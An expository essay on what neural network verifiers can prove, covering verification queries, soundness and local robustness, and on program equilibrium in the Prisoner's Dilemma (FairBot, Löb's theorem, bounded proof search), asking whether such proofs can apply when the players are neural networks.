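# What neural network verifiers can certify and what program equilibrium requires

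## Neural networks, verification queries and games between programs

Neural network verification is a branch of computer science that looks for mathematical proofs about how a neural network behaves. A proof covers every input in some set, even an infinite one, while testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. Program equilibrium is an idea from game theory about players that are computer programs and can read each other's code before they move. Some of those programs choose their move by searching for a proof about what the other player will do. Both fields therefore involve proofs about the behaviour of software, though they started from different problems. Verification began with image classifiers and aircraft controllers that fail in unexpected ways, and program equilibrium began with the puzzle of why two rational players should ever cooperate.

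### Networks

A neural network is a function from one list of numbers to another. For an image classifier the input list holds the brightness of every pixel and the output list holds one score per label. The label with the highest score is the network's answer. In a feed-forward network the numbers pass through a series of layers, always forwards. Each layer first applies an affine map: it multiplies the incoming numbers by fixed weights, adds up the products and adds a constant called a bias. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. The usual choice in verification research is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive number as it is and turns a negative number into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If x₀ is the input, layer i computes

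xᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢxᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ),

where the matrix Wᵢ holds the layer's weights and the vector bᵢ its biases. The last layer often skips the ReLU, so that scores can be negative.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a verifier of the same name, uses a toy network as its running example. The network has one input x and two ReLU units. One unit computes max(0, x), the other max(0, −x), and the output is their sum. An input of 0.5 gives 0.5 + 0, and the output equals the input whenever the input is not negative. Without the ReLUs, x and −x would cancel and the output would always be zero.

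Training sets a network's weights and biases. These are its parameters, and their number is the usual measure of its size. Katz and colleagues tried their verifier on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and returns a score for each of five possible advisories, which range from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units, and 13,305 parameters in all: 300 in the first layer, 2,550 in each of the next five and 255 in the output layer. These small networks are still a benchmark at VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for verifiers. The largest network in the 2026 edition, an image classifier called VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters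 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

Once training ends, the parameters are constants and the network is an ordinary program. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, takes this as the starting point for the field. A feed-forward network is simpler than most programs because it has no loops, so it always halts, and anyone who has the parameters can run it on any input. But no person can work out by hand what a large network will do across a whole range of inputs, so that task requires a verifier.

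### Verification queries

A verification query consists of a network N, a set of inputs and a condition on outputs. It asks whether N's output meets the condition for every input in the set. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, write Φ for the test that picks out the inputs and Ψ for the condition on the outputs, so that the query becomes:

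for every x, if Φ(x) holds, does Ψ(N(x)) hold?

Albarghouthi describes a query about ACAS Xu that covers all situations in which the other aircraft is slow and at least 55,947 feet away while one's own aircraft is fast. The property to be proved is that the network's score for "clear of conflict", which means doing nothing, stays below 1,500. Lower scores are better, so a proof would guarantee that the network never rates doing nothing as a very bad choice in these situations.

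A verifier is a program that tries to answer such queries. It may return a proof that the condition holds throughout the set, or a counterexample, which is an input in the set whose output breaks the condition. It may also answer "unknown" if its method is too coarse or it runs out of time. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) codes these answers as 1, −1 and 0. Suppose the query is whether the toy network's output stays below 0.5 for all inputs between 0 and 1. The input 0.5 is a counterexample. The output never exceeds 1 on the same set, but no number of test runs could prove this, because there are infinitely many inputs between 0 and 1.

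An outsider can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but can't check a bare claim of proof this way. The organisers of VNN-COMP generally don't know the right answers in advance, so when two tools disagree, they run the network on the alleged counterexample to settle the dispute. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

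With a penalty like that, a competitive verifier has to be sound, meaning that it never declares a false property proved. SobolBox, one of the 2026 entrants, is unsound because it only estimates the range of a network's outputs, using sampling and optimisation. It reports that a property holds if nothing in the estimated range violates it, but the true range may be wider. Such answers are high-confidence but unsound, according to the tool's own description in the competition report.

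A complete verifier is a sound verifier that always determines whether the property holds, given enough time. The Reluplex algorithm is complete, but on the ACAS Xu query above it ran out of time on 4 of the 45 networks. An incomplete verifier is also sound, but it may answer "unknown" even when the property holds. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant that Ladner and colleagues describe, is incomplete. It searches for a counterexample, then calculates limits that the outputs cannot exceed, and answers "unknown" if those limits are too loose to show whether the property holds.

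These definitions describe methods on paper, but real tools mostly calculate with rounded numbers. Katz and colleagues concede that their safeguards against rounding error increase confidence in Reluplex's answers but do not guarantee soundness.

### Local robustness

Most verification research asks about a single property, as *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) notes. The property is local robustness: the network's decision is the same for every input within a fixed distance of one given input. Let x₀ be the given input, c the label to which the network gives the highest score there, and ε a positive number. The network N is locally robust at x₀ with radius ε if

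N(x)_c > N(x)_j for every label j ≠ c and every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε.

‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change in any one coordinate. In an image, every pixel may therefore get brighter or darker by up to ε, independently of the others. Albarghouthi's example is a handwritten 7 from a standard collection of digits, with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels whose brightness runs from 0 to 1. With ε = 0.1, the region around that image contains versions that are slightly brighter, slightly darker, or faintly speckled anywhere. A version with a solid spot of ink is outside the region, because the spot changes a few pixels by much more than 0.1.

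Robustness is popular partly because it is easy to write down. Albarghouthi observes that nobody can state mathematically what it means to recognise a cat, so nobody can ask a verifier to prove that a network does it correctly. Local robustness avoids this problem because it refers only to the network's own answer at x₀. But that answer may be wrong. A network that reads the 7 and every nearby image as a 1 is still locally robust at x₀.

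The proof also covers only the neighbourhood of x₀, so each input needs its own proof. Katz and colleagues tested five arbitrary inputs on one ACAS Xu network. At one input, Reluplex found a counterexample within radius 0.05 and could prove robustness only at 0.025, while at another it proved robustness at 0.1.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The game-theoretic half of the subject begins with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs, with player 1's listed first:

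| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting raises a player's payoff by one unit, whatever the other player (the counterpart) does, and lowers the counterpart's payoff by two. A player who defects gets 3 instead of 2 if the counterpart cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the counterpart defects.

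A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither player can gain by switching alone. Mutual defection is one, since a player who switches to cooperation drops from 1 to 0. It is the only one, because every other outcome includes at least one cooperator, who would gain 1 by defecting. Both players would still prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 2 each. Concern for reputation gives them no further reason to cooperate, because there is no second round and Critch stipulates that the payoffs already include any damage to reputation.

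### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, changed the rules in one respect. Each player submits a program instead of a move, and a computer runs the two programs, each of which can read the text of both. Tennenholtz took the idea from John von Neumann's early work on computer design, in which a program is a set of instructions and also a file that other programs can read. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different program. If U₁(p₁, p₂) is player 1's payoff when the players submit p₁ and p₂, the definition requires that

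U₁(p₁, p₂) ≥ U₁(q, p₂) for every program q,

and the same for player 2. It is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, but of the game of choosing programs.

One simple program compares the two texts, cooperates if they are identical and otherwise defects. Critch calls it IsMeBot. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot and credits earlier versions to Howard and McAfee. If both players submit it, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. If player 1 submits anything else, the texts no longer match, so player 2's program defects, and player 1 gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating, both worse than 2. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium, and it produces mutual cooperation in a game played only once.

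The argument works because the counterpart's program can now detect a change of plan. In the ordinary game, a player can switch to defection without affecting the counterpart's move, but here the switch alters the text of the player's program, which changes the counterpart's move. A cleverer replacement program would not help, because the counterpart's program compares only the texts. Comparing texts also avoids the endless loop that could arise if each program ran the other to find out its move.

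Access to source code does not guarantee cooperation. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that two programs that always defect also form a program equilibrium, because no program can earn more than 1 against one that always defects.

The copy-recognising program has a more practical weakness. Suppose player 1 adds a comment to the code, a line meant for human readers that the computer skips. Each player's program compares its own text with the other's, finds a difference and defects, so each player gets 1 instead of 2. Critch notes that the same thing happens when one program is in Python and the other in C++. Levine (2026) writes in *Math for AI Safety* that even a difference in formatting is enough, since the texts have to match byte for byte. In practice the players would have to agree on the exact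 file beforehand.

One could give the program a list of acceptable texts. Barasz and colleagues find this unsatisfying because somebody, rather than the program itself, has to work out in advance which programs belong on the list. They propose FairBot, which cooperates exactly when it finds a proof that its counterpart will cooperate with it. Comments and formatting then don't matter, as long as the proof exists and FairBot can find it.

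Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026) observe in *Parametric Open Source Games* that most research on such games concerns symbolic programs, whereas modern learning systems are long vectors of parameters. The definitions do not exclude neural networks, since Duclaux and colleagues list model weights among the things that can count as a player's program. Todorov and colleagues suggest, as future work, that players might reveal certifiable properties of their parameters instead of the parameters themselves. Verifiers already certify some properties of trained networks, which raises the question of whether their proofs could serve as the proofs that cooperating programs search for.

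## What a program must prove before it cooperates

### FairBot

In the version that Barasz and colleagues define, FairBot searches for its proof in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard list of axioms about the natural numbers, before it cooperates. If there is no such proof, FairBot defects. PA can also express statements about programs, because a program is text and any text can be encoded as a number. "Program X cooperates when it reads program Y" becomes a very long statement of arithmetic.

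No counterpart can exploit FairBot, provided that PA proves only true statements about programs. FairBot cooperates only if it has found a proof that the counterpart cooperates, so the counterpart does cooperate. With Critch's payoffs, a player facing FairBot can therefore get at most 2, from mutual cooperation, and never the 3 that comes from defecting against a cooperator. So if two FairBots cooperate with each other, neither player gains by submitting a different program, and the pair is a program equilibrium.

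Two FairBots cooperate with each other, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. This result is not obvious, since each program cooperates only after finding a proof that the other will. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call the program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". They asked around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the two programs would do, and about 95% guessed that they would find no proof and defect.

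### Löb's theorem

By Löb's theorem, if a proof system can prove that a sentence would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the sentence itself. Critch and colleagues retell a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a cure that works only if the patient believes in it. Smullyan argues from Löb's theorem that the cure must work.

In symbols, PA ⊢ φ means that a PA proof of φ exists. This is a remark about PA, made from outside. □φ is a sentence of PA itself, and it means that some number encodes a PA proof of φ. Löb's theorem is then:

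if PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

Löb's theorem requires PA itself to prove □φ → φ, which it can do only for sentences that it can prove anyway. The theorem therefore doesn't make every φ provable, even though anyone who trusts PA believes the implication for every φ. If φ is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, then □φ → φ amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, so PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. As Levine notes, this special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

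The proof starts with any sentence φ for which PA proves □φ → φ. It uses a self-referential sentence Ψ, which reads "if this sentence has a proof, then φ". A standard result in logic guarantees that such a sentence exists and that PA proves Ψ is equivalent to □Ψ → φ.

1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Checking a proof is a mechanical calculation, and PA can reproduce it, so PA also proves □Ψ.
2. Ψ and □Ψ together give φ, so φ has a proof as well. PA can carry out this reasoning too, which means that it proves □Ψ → □φ.
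3. PA proves □φ → φ by assumption, so it proves □Ψ → φ.
4. But □Ψ → φ is equivalent to Ψ, so PA has now proved Ψ.
5. Since Ψ has a proof, PA proves □Ψ, and by step 3 it proves φ.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

If the two FairBots have identical texts, the theorem applies at once. Let φ be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If φ has a proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, so □φ → φ holds, and PA can verify this by inspecting the code. Barasz and colleagues, who credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev, regard the identical texts as an accident and also give a proof for two FairBots with different code. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". The proof has five lines:

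1. PA ⊢ (□A → B) ∧ (□B → A). This comes from reading the two programs. FairBot 2 cooperates if there is a proof of A, and FairBot 1 cooperates if there is a proof of B.
2. PA ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). If both proofs exist, both programs cooperate.
3. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). A proof of "A and B" becomes a proof of A, or of B, with one more step.
4. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). This joins lines 3 and 2: if there is a proof that both programs cooperate, then both cooperate.
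5. PA ⊢ A ∧ B. This is Löb's theorem, with "A and B" in the place of φ.

So there is a proof that both cooperate. Each program's search turns up the part it needs, and both do cooperate.

Only line 1 uses a fact about the programs, which is that each one cooperates if there is a proof that the other will. The programs can otherwise differ in any way, including the language they are written in. Barasz and colleagues add that the two FairBots need not search for proofs in the same formal system, as long as the systems have enough theorems in common.

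Löb's theorem can lead programs to defect as well as to cooperate. Critch and colleagues also describe a mirror image of FairBot called CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". It searches for a proof that its counterpart will defect, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. The same reasoning shows that two CUPODs defect against each other if their searches are long enough, even though CUPOD looks friendlier than FairBot. A proof that both will defect would make both defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

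### A limit on the length of proofs

FairBot as described so far is not strictly a program. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, points out that no procedure can decide, for every sentence, whether PA proves it. A search for a proof that doesn't exist would go on forever. Critch (2016) therefore defined FairBot_k, which gives up and defects once it has examined every proof up to a certain length. The limit is

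k + G(length of the counterpart's code),

where k is a number written into FairBot_k and G is an increasing function.

Critch's cooperation theorem covers a broader class of programs than FairBot_k. Write □ₙφ for "φ has a proof of at most n symbols" and |Opp| for the length of the counterpart's code. A program A_k is G-fair if the proof system can prove that, for every counterpart Opp,

□ₙ[Opp cooperates with A_k] → [A_k cooperates with Opp], where n = k + G(|Opp|).

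A G-fair program therefore cooperates whenever there is a proof within the allowance that its counterpart will cooperate. By the theorem, for any two G-fair programs A and B, there is a threshold r such that A_m and B_n cooperate with each other whenever m and n are both greater than r. The two programs can have different texts and different parameters.

The main tool is a version of Löb's theorem for limited resources. *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2019) presents it as a result about formal verification software and theorem provers. Let p[k] be a claim that depends on a number k. Suppose a proof system proves that, for all large k, p[k] is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) symbols. Then the system proves p[k] for all sufficiently large k. The function f must grow faster than the logarithm of k, which is roughly the number of digits in k.

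Critch requires the allowance G(ℓ) to satisfy G(ℓ) > 6f(2^ℓ) for a counterpart whose code has length ℓ. The 2^ℓ makes sense because a text of ℓ binary digits can contain a parameter nearly that large. Since f grows faster than the logarithm, f(2^ℓ) grows faster than ℓ, so the allowance must grow faster than the length of the counterpart's code.

The length of a counterpart's code hardly matters when it is a few dozen lines, but a neural network's code includes all its weights. In the proof system of Duclaux and colleagues, a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, and the sentence "this counterpart will cooperate with me" has to identify the counterpart. VGGNet16 has 138 million parameters, which would take about 1.1 billion digits to write out at eight digits each. A player with a fixed limit of one million symbols could not write down the claim it must prove, unless the weights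 compressed very well. It would therefore defect against every network of that size, including those that cooperate. Critch's limit on proof length prevents this by growing with the length of the counterpart's code, though a higher limit also means a longer search.

Critch and colleagues use DefectBot, the program that always defects, to illustrate how large k might need to be. A proof that DefectBot defects does not fit into ten characters, but they expect it to fit into a billion, or around 200,000 pages. Nobody has worked out how large k must be for two FairBots. Critch shows only that a threshold exists. Levine, who refers to a "repaired" version of Critch's cooperation argument, lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem and suggests starting with a table of the smallest k that works for two specific programs in a weak proof system.

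The existence of a threshold is better established, at least for two copies of a FairBot with a fixed limit. Critch derived the bounded theorem by assuming that the proof system is efficient, including that it can verify a proof of length ℓ in a number of symbols proportional to ℓ. Duclaux and colleagues chose a specific system, proved a weaker bound for it (a polynomial of degree 16), and showed that this bound is enough for a threshold to exist. A computer checked every step of their proof.

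### Proving less, and proving more

Before cooperating, FairBot must prove that its counterpart will cooperate. Critch and colleagues describe a program called CIMCIC that needs to prove only a weaker claim, "if I cooperate, then my counterpart cooperates". CIMCIC is still unexploitable, because whenever it cooperates, it has proved the implication and made the "if" part true, so its counterpart cooperates too. The bounded version of Löb's theorem applies here as well, so two CIMCICs cooperate with each other instead of waiting forever, and each also cooperates with FairBot.

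PrudentBot has to prove more than FairBot does. Barasz and colleagues introduced it because FairBot cooperates even with CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, and so gets a payoff of 2 when defecting would have given it 3. They use the example of a person with a cold to argue that defecting against CooperateBot need not be wrong. The person can stay at home or go out and infect others, while the virus can stay mild or mutate into something dangerous. The payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, but nobody feels obliged to spread the virus in return.

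PrudentBot cooperates only if it finds proofs of two facts:

- the counterpart cooperates with PrudentBot;
- the counterpart defects against DefectBot.

CooperateBot fails the test because it cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes because it never cooperates with a defector. PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate with each other, as do two PrudentBots, by the same circular argument that leads two FairBots to cooperate.

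A test that involves some other program is unavoidable. Barasz and colleagues show that if a program's move depends only on what PA can prove about the counterpart's move towards it, and the program provably cooperates with FairBot, then it also cooperates with CooperateBot. The program can't tell the two counterparts apart, because both provably cooperate with it and it has no other information about them.

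The extra test also requires a stronger system than PA. Proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot means proving that FairBot's search fails, i.e. that PA contains no proof of "DefectBot cooperates". PA cannot prove this, because an inconsistent system proves every sentence and PA cannot prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore searches for the proof in PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. PA proves that DefectBot defects. If PA is consistent, it cannot also prove that DefectBot cooperates, so FairBot finds no proof and defects.

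Limiting proof length makes the difficulty worse. Critch and colleagues left open whether a bounded PrudentBot exists. Duclaux and colleagues have since built one, but they can't say whether it cooperates with itself or with FairBot. That depends on whether there is a short proof that a search of length k fails.

When a proof search of length k fails, there is not always a proof of length k of what the program does next. Consider a program that searches, with limit k, for a proof that it defects against itself. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. A proof within the limit would make the program cooperate, which would make the proved claim false. A sound system therefore contains no such proof, and the program defects, but the system cannot prove this within the limit. Whether bounded PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself depends on how many symbols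 the system needs to prove that it has no contradiction of length n or less. It is unknown whether about n symbols are enough. If they are not, bounded PrudentBot defects in both cases.

### Three conditions

Informal descriptions of these programs tend to run together three different conditions. Each applies to a player facing some stated class of counterparts.

- **Conditional cooperation:** if the counterpart cooperates with the player, the player cooperates with it.
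- **Unexploitability:** if the player cooperates with the counterpart, the counterpart cooperates in return.
- **Cooperation given a proof:** if there is a proof, within the player's allowance, that the counterpart cooperates with the player, the player cooperates with it.

Conditional cooperation requires a program to cooperate with everyone who cooperates, which is weaker than a promise to treat others as they treat you. CooperateBot satisfies it by cooperating with everyone, and a player who defects against CooperateBot gets 3 instead of 2. Conditional cooperation alone therefore doesn't deter defection. Unexploitability does, but it can't produce cooperation by itself, since DefectBot, which always defects, satisfies it.

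An ideal player would have both properties, so it would cooperate with exactly those players that cooperate with it. But no program that always halts can do this against every counterpart that always halts. If P were such a program, we could build a counterpart Q that contains a copy of P, runs it on Q's own text, and then does the opposite of what P does. (A standard trick lets programs reproduce their own text.) Q always halts because P does. If P cooperates with Q, then Q defects and P is exploitable. If P defects, then Q cooperates and P has broken conditional cooperation.

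More computing power or a cleverer P would not help, because Q runs P, whatever P is. But the argument requires Q to be among the possible counterparts. If the only possible counterparts are CooperateBot and DefectBot, a program that recognises their two texts satisfies both conditions.

### What conditioning on proof costs

FairBot_k avoids the contradiction because it acts on proofs, and some true sentences have no proof within its length limit. Suppose Q is built as before, with FairBot_k as P. If FairBot_k found a proof that Q cooperates, it would cooperate, Q would defect, and the proof would be wrong. A sound system has no such proof within the limit, so FairBot_k finds none and defects, and Q cooperates. The sentence "Q cooperates with FairBot_k" is true and can be proved by writing out FairBot_k's entire search and showing that it fails, but that proof is too long for FairBot_k to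 find. FairBot_k remains unexploitable, but it defects against a program that cooperates with it.

Q is contrived to cause trouble, but FairBot_k responds to CUPOD in the same way. Critch and colleagues conjectured that FairBot defects while CUPOD cooperates, and Duclaux and colleagues proved it for their system. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in FairBot's code produces CUPOD. The same swap turns any proof into another proof of equal length, so the two programs must make opposite moves. FairBot must be the one that defects, because it never cooperates with a program that defects.

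CUPOD, by contrast, defects only after proving that its counterpart defects, so it never defects against a cooperator. It satisfies conditional cooperation against every halting counterpart, but it is exploitable.

| Program | Conditional cooperation | Unexploitability | Cooperation given a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | yes | no | yes |
| DefectBot | no | yes | no |
| CliqueBot | no | yes | no |
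| CUPOD | yes | no | yes, but not provably |
| FairBot_k | no | yes | yes |
| PrudentBot | no | yes | no |

CUPOD's entry in the last column shows why Critch's definition of G-fairness requires the implication to be provable as well as true. If there is a proof that the counterpart cooperates, then there is no proof that it defects, so CUPOD cooperates. But to prove this for every k, the proof system would have to prove that it never contradicts itself, which it cannot do. CUPOD is therefore not G-fair, so Critch's theorem, which would imply that two CUPODs cooperate, does not apply to it.

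In practice FairBot_k would lose more from counterparts with complicated code than from contrarians. Critch and colleagues observe that it rewards only legible cooperation, which it can verify within its limit. A counterpart made of "spaghetti code" may be willing to cooperate with cooperators, but if FairBot_k can't verify this, it defects. If the counterpart also defects, each player gets 1 instead of 2.

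The search also takes a lot of computation. The simplest method checks every possible string in alphabetical order until it finds a valid proof. The time this takes grows exponentially with the length of the proof, multiplying by the size of the alphabet with each extra symbol allowed. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem holds whatever the order of the search. If the right proof happened to come first, two FairBots would finish in a fraction of a second.

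## The cooperation condition when the players are neural networks

FairBot and its relatives are short programs that search for proofs. A trained network usually contains no such search. Suppose each player submits a feed-forward network instead. Network A receives a list of numbers e(B) that describes its counterpart B, and outputs a single number A(e(B)). A cooperates if that number is positive and defects otherwise. B does the same with e(A).

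### Four claims about A

Four claims about A form a ladder, from a single case up to whole classes of counterparts:

- **Point statement:** A(e(B)) > 0. In words, A cooperates with this particular B.
- **Local robustness:** for every x with ‖x − e(B)‖∞ ≤ ε, A(x) > 0. A still cooperates if every number in B's description shifts by up to ε.
- **Conditional cooperation over a class 𝓑:** for every B in 𝓑, if B(e(A)) > 0, then A(e(B)) > 0.
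- **Unexploitability over 𝓑:** for every B in 𝓑, if A(e(B)) > 0, then B(e(A)) > 0.

The point statement has no "for every" in it. Local robustness covers every list of numbers close to a given list, but no others, which is the usual kind of verification query. Conditional cooperation and unexploitability range over networks, and both involve B's output as well as A's, so a proof has to handle two networks at once.

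Local robustness implies the point statement, because e(B) lies in its own neighbourhood. It implies neither of the claims about a class, and it can conflict with unexploitability. Suppose e(B) lists B's weights and biases, and B cooperates with A by a narrow margin, with an output of 0.05. Subtracting 0.1 from the bias in B's last layer produces a network B′ whose output is −0.05, so B′ defects, although its description is within 0.1 of B's. If A is locally robust at e(B) with radius 0.1, then A cooperates with B′, and B′ exploits it. An image classifier should ignore small changes, since a slightly darker 7 is still a 7, but a small change to a network's weights can turn a cooperator into a defector, and A should then change its move.

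### One run settles a point statement

Anyone who has A's weights and B's description, e(B), can find out whether A cooperates with B by running A once on e(B). Running B once on e(A) gives B's move. Neither run triggers the other, because each network reads the other's description without executing it. Two fixed networks that each make a single choice therefore need no verifier. Duclaux and colleagues note that a successful simulation is a proof by computation of what the simulated program does.

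When FairBot's counterpart is a neural network, FairBot only needs to know the network's output on one input, FairBot's own description. It can run the network on that input and keep a record of the calculation as its proof. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) object that if the counterpart is a large neural network, it may be "difficult or impossible to prove things about its output", which is too pessimistic about a single move.

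A program could even do without the proof by running its counterpart on the program's own description and copying the move. Against feed-forward networks, this copying program satisfies both conditional cooperation and unexploitability, because the two moves are always the same. The contrarian that rules out such a player in general is not a feed-forward network. It would have to run the copying program, which would run the contrarian, and so on forever, whereas a feed-forward network always halts. Two copying programs that faced each other would also loop forever.

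Language models usually choose their output at random from probabilities that the network calculates. Those probabilities can be read from the calculation, though not from a single sample, so "A cooperates with probability at least 0.99" is still a point statement if one word decides the move. Critch and colleagues analyse a randomised FairBot that cooperates with probability q once it has proved that its counterpart cooperates with probability at least q. If the limit on proof length is large enough, two of these programs playing each other both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 0.98 for q = 0.99.

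### How long the record of a run would be

A proof that merely records a run can be very long. The following estimate is for a model with a trillion parameters, and makes four assumptions:

- The model uses every parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) that it processes.
- Each parameter costs two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. Both Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to measuring computation, and JAX's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* use this count. The estimate ignores the extra work of comparing tokens with each other.
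- The proof system accepts one rounded arithmetic operation as a single step.
- Each step takes 50 characters, enough for two numbers, their result and references to earlier steps.

| What the model reads | Tokens | Operations | Characters in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single token | 1 | 2 × 10¹² | 10¹⁴ |
| A short program such as FairBot | 1,000 | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁷ |
| Another trillion-parameter model, one weight per token | 10¹² | 2 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ |

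Critch and colleagues count a billion characters as 200,000 pages. At that rate, the record for a single token would fill 20 billion pages, or 100 terabytes as a computer file, which fits on a handful of large hard disks. The record for a model that reads another model's weights would be a trillion times longer. If the proof had to derive each operation from the axioms of arithmetic, and each derivation took 1,000 characters, every figure in the last column would be 20 times larger.

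Many large models use only some of their parameters at a time. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that uses 49 billion of them for each token. The record for one token would then be about 5 trillion characters. Writing out all the weights at eight digits each would take nearly 13 trillion characters, so the proof would need more space to identify the model than to record its computation for one token.

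The theory still holds at these lengths. Critch lets FairBot's allowance G(ℓ) be any increasing function above a certain lower bound, where ℓ is the length of the counterpart's code. A trillion weights at eight digits each make ℓ = 8 × 10¹², so G(ℓ) = 2ℓ² would cover even the last row of the table. FairBot could write the proof down while running the network, so it wouldn't have to search through every string of that length. The obstacle is the computation required, which grows in proportion to the length of the record.

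Cryptographic evidence can be much shorter. A system called zkLLM produces a cryptographic proof that a computer ran a language model correctly. For Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the proof takes 388.3 seconds to produce and 2.36 seconds to check, and occupies 183 kilobytes. On the assumptions above, a written record of the same model processing one token would be nearly four million times as long. But a cryptographic proof is convincing because forging one would take an infeasible amount of computation, not because it is a derivation from axioms. A FairBot that accepted it would therefore depend on the assumption that forgery is infeasible as well as on logic.

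### Where universal claims come back

Running A against B shows whether the two networks cooperate, but not whether either player could have gained by submitting a different network. Player 2 can improve on mutual cooperation only by submitting a network that defects while A cooperates with it. A pair of networks that cooperate with each other is therefore a program equilibrium exactly when each is unexploitable over all the networks the other player could submit. Conditional cooperation isn't necessary, because the pair would still be an equilibrium if A defected against many other networks that would cooperate with it.

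Player 1 needs to know that A is unexploitable before submitting it, but testing A on a sample of counterparts gives only weak evidence, because each test shows only how A responds to one counterpart. If player 2 can obtain A in advance, player 2 can run it against one candidate after another and submit the first defector that A cooperates with. One such defector is enough to exploit A, even if A passed all of player 1's tests.

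Universal claims also matter when the players act more than once. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes subgame perfect equilibrium, a standard requirement for games with many steps. It requires that no player can gain by changing policy after any history of the game, including histories that nobody expected. If each step brings one of ten possible observations, a game of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible sequences of observations.

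A could run a copy of B at every step to find out B's next move, which would again be a series of point statements. This doesn't help if A has to act first. Suppose A delivers goods today and B is due to pay next month. A can't run B on next month's input today, because that input doesn't exist yet. A would need a claim about every input B might receive by then.

Universal claims are needed again, for a different reason, when both players search for proofs. Each search stops at its limit, so running the two programs would eventually reveal both moves. But neither player could find a record of that run within its own limit, because the record of an exhaustive search is exponentially longer than the proofs it examines. The short proof that they can find relies on Löb's theorem. In Critch's version, each player must provably satisfy the fairness condition, which is a claim about every counterpart.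 A fixed feed-forward network could not search for ever longer proofs by itself, so it would need another program to do the searching.

### A worked example with two features

Suppose e(B) consists of just two numbers between 0 and 1. The number s is a score for how cooperative B is, and n is an irrelevant feature, such as the time of day when B's owner submitted it. A has two ReLU units and computes

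y = ReLU(2s − 1) − ReLU(n − 0.5) − 0.1.

A cooperates if y is positive. The unit that depends on n is the kind of flaw that training can produce if the cooperators in the training data happen to have low values of n.

At the point (0.9, 0.2), y = 0.8 − 0 − 0.1 = 0.7, so A cooperates. In the box of radius 0.1 around that point, s runs from 0.8 to 1 and n from 0.1 to 0.3. Throughout the box, the unit for s outputs at least 0.6 and the unit for n outputs zero, so y is at least 0.5. This is well above the threshold for cooperation, which proves local robustness.

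Suppose a counterpart cooperates exactly when its score s is at least 0.6. Conditional cooperation requires y to be positive for every s from 0.6 to 1 and every n from 0 to 1. The worst case is (0.6, 1), where y = 0.2 − 0.5 − 0.1 = −0.4, so A defects against a cooperator. A also defects throughout the triangle with corners at (0.6, 0.6), (0.6, 1) and (0.8, 1), which makes up 10% of the region.

A is also exploitable. At (0.58, 0.2), y = 0.16 − 0 − 0.1 = 0.06, so A cooperates, but a counterpart with a score of 0.58 defects.

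A larger box around (0.9, 0.2) would not expose either problem. Local robustness holds there for every radius below 1/3, and no box that small contains n = 1 or a score below 0.566. At radius 1/3 local robustness fails, because y falls to zero at one corner of the box.

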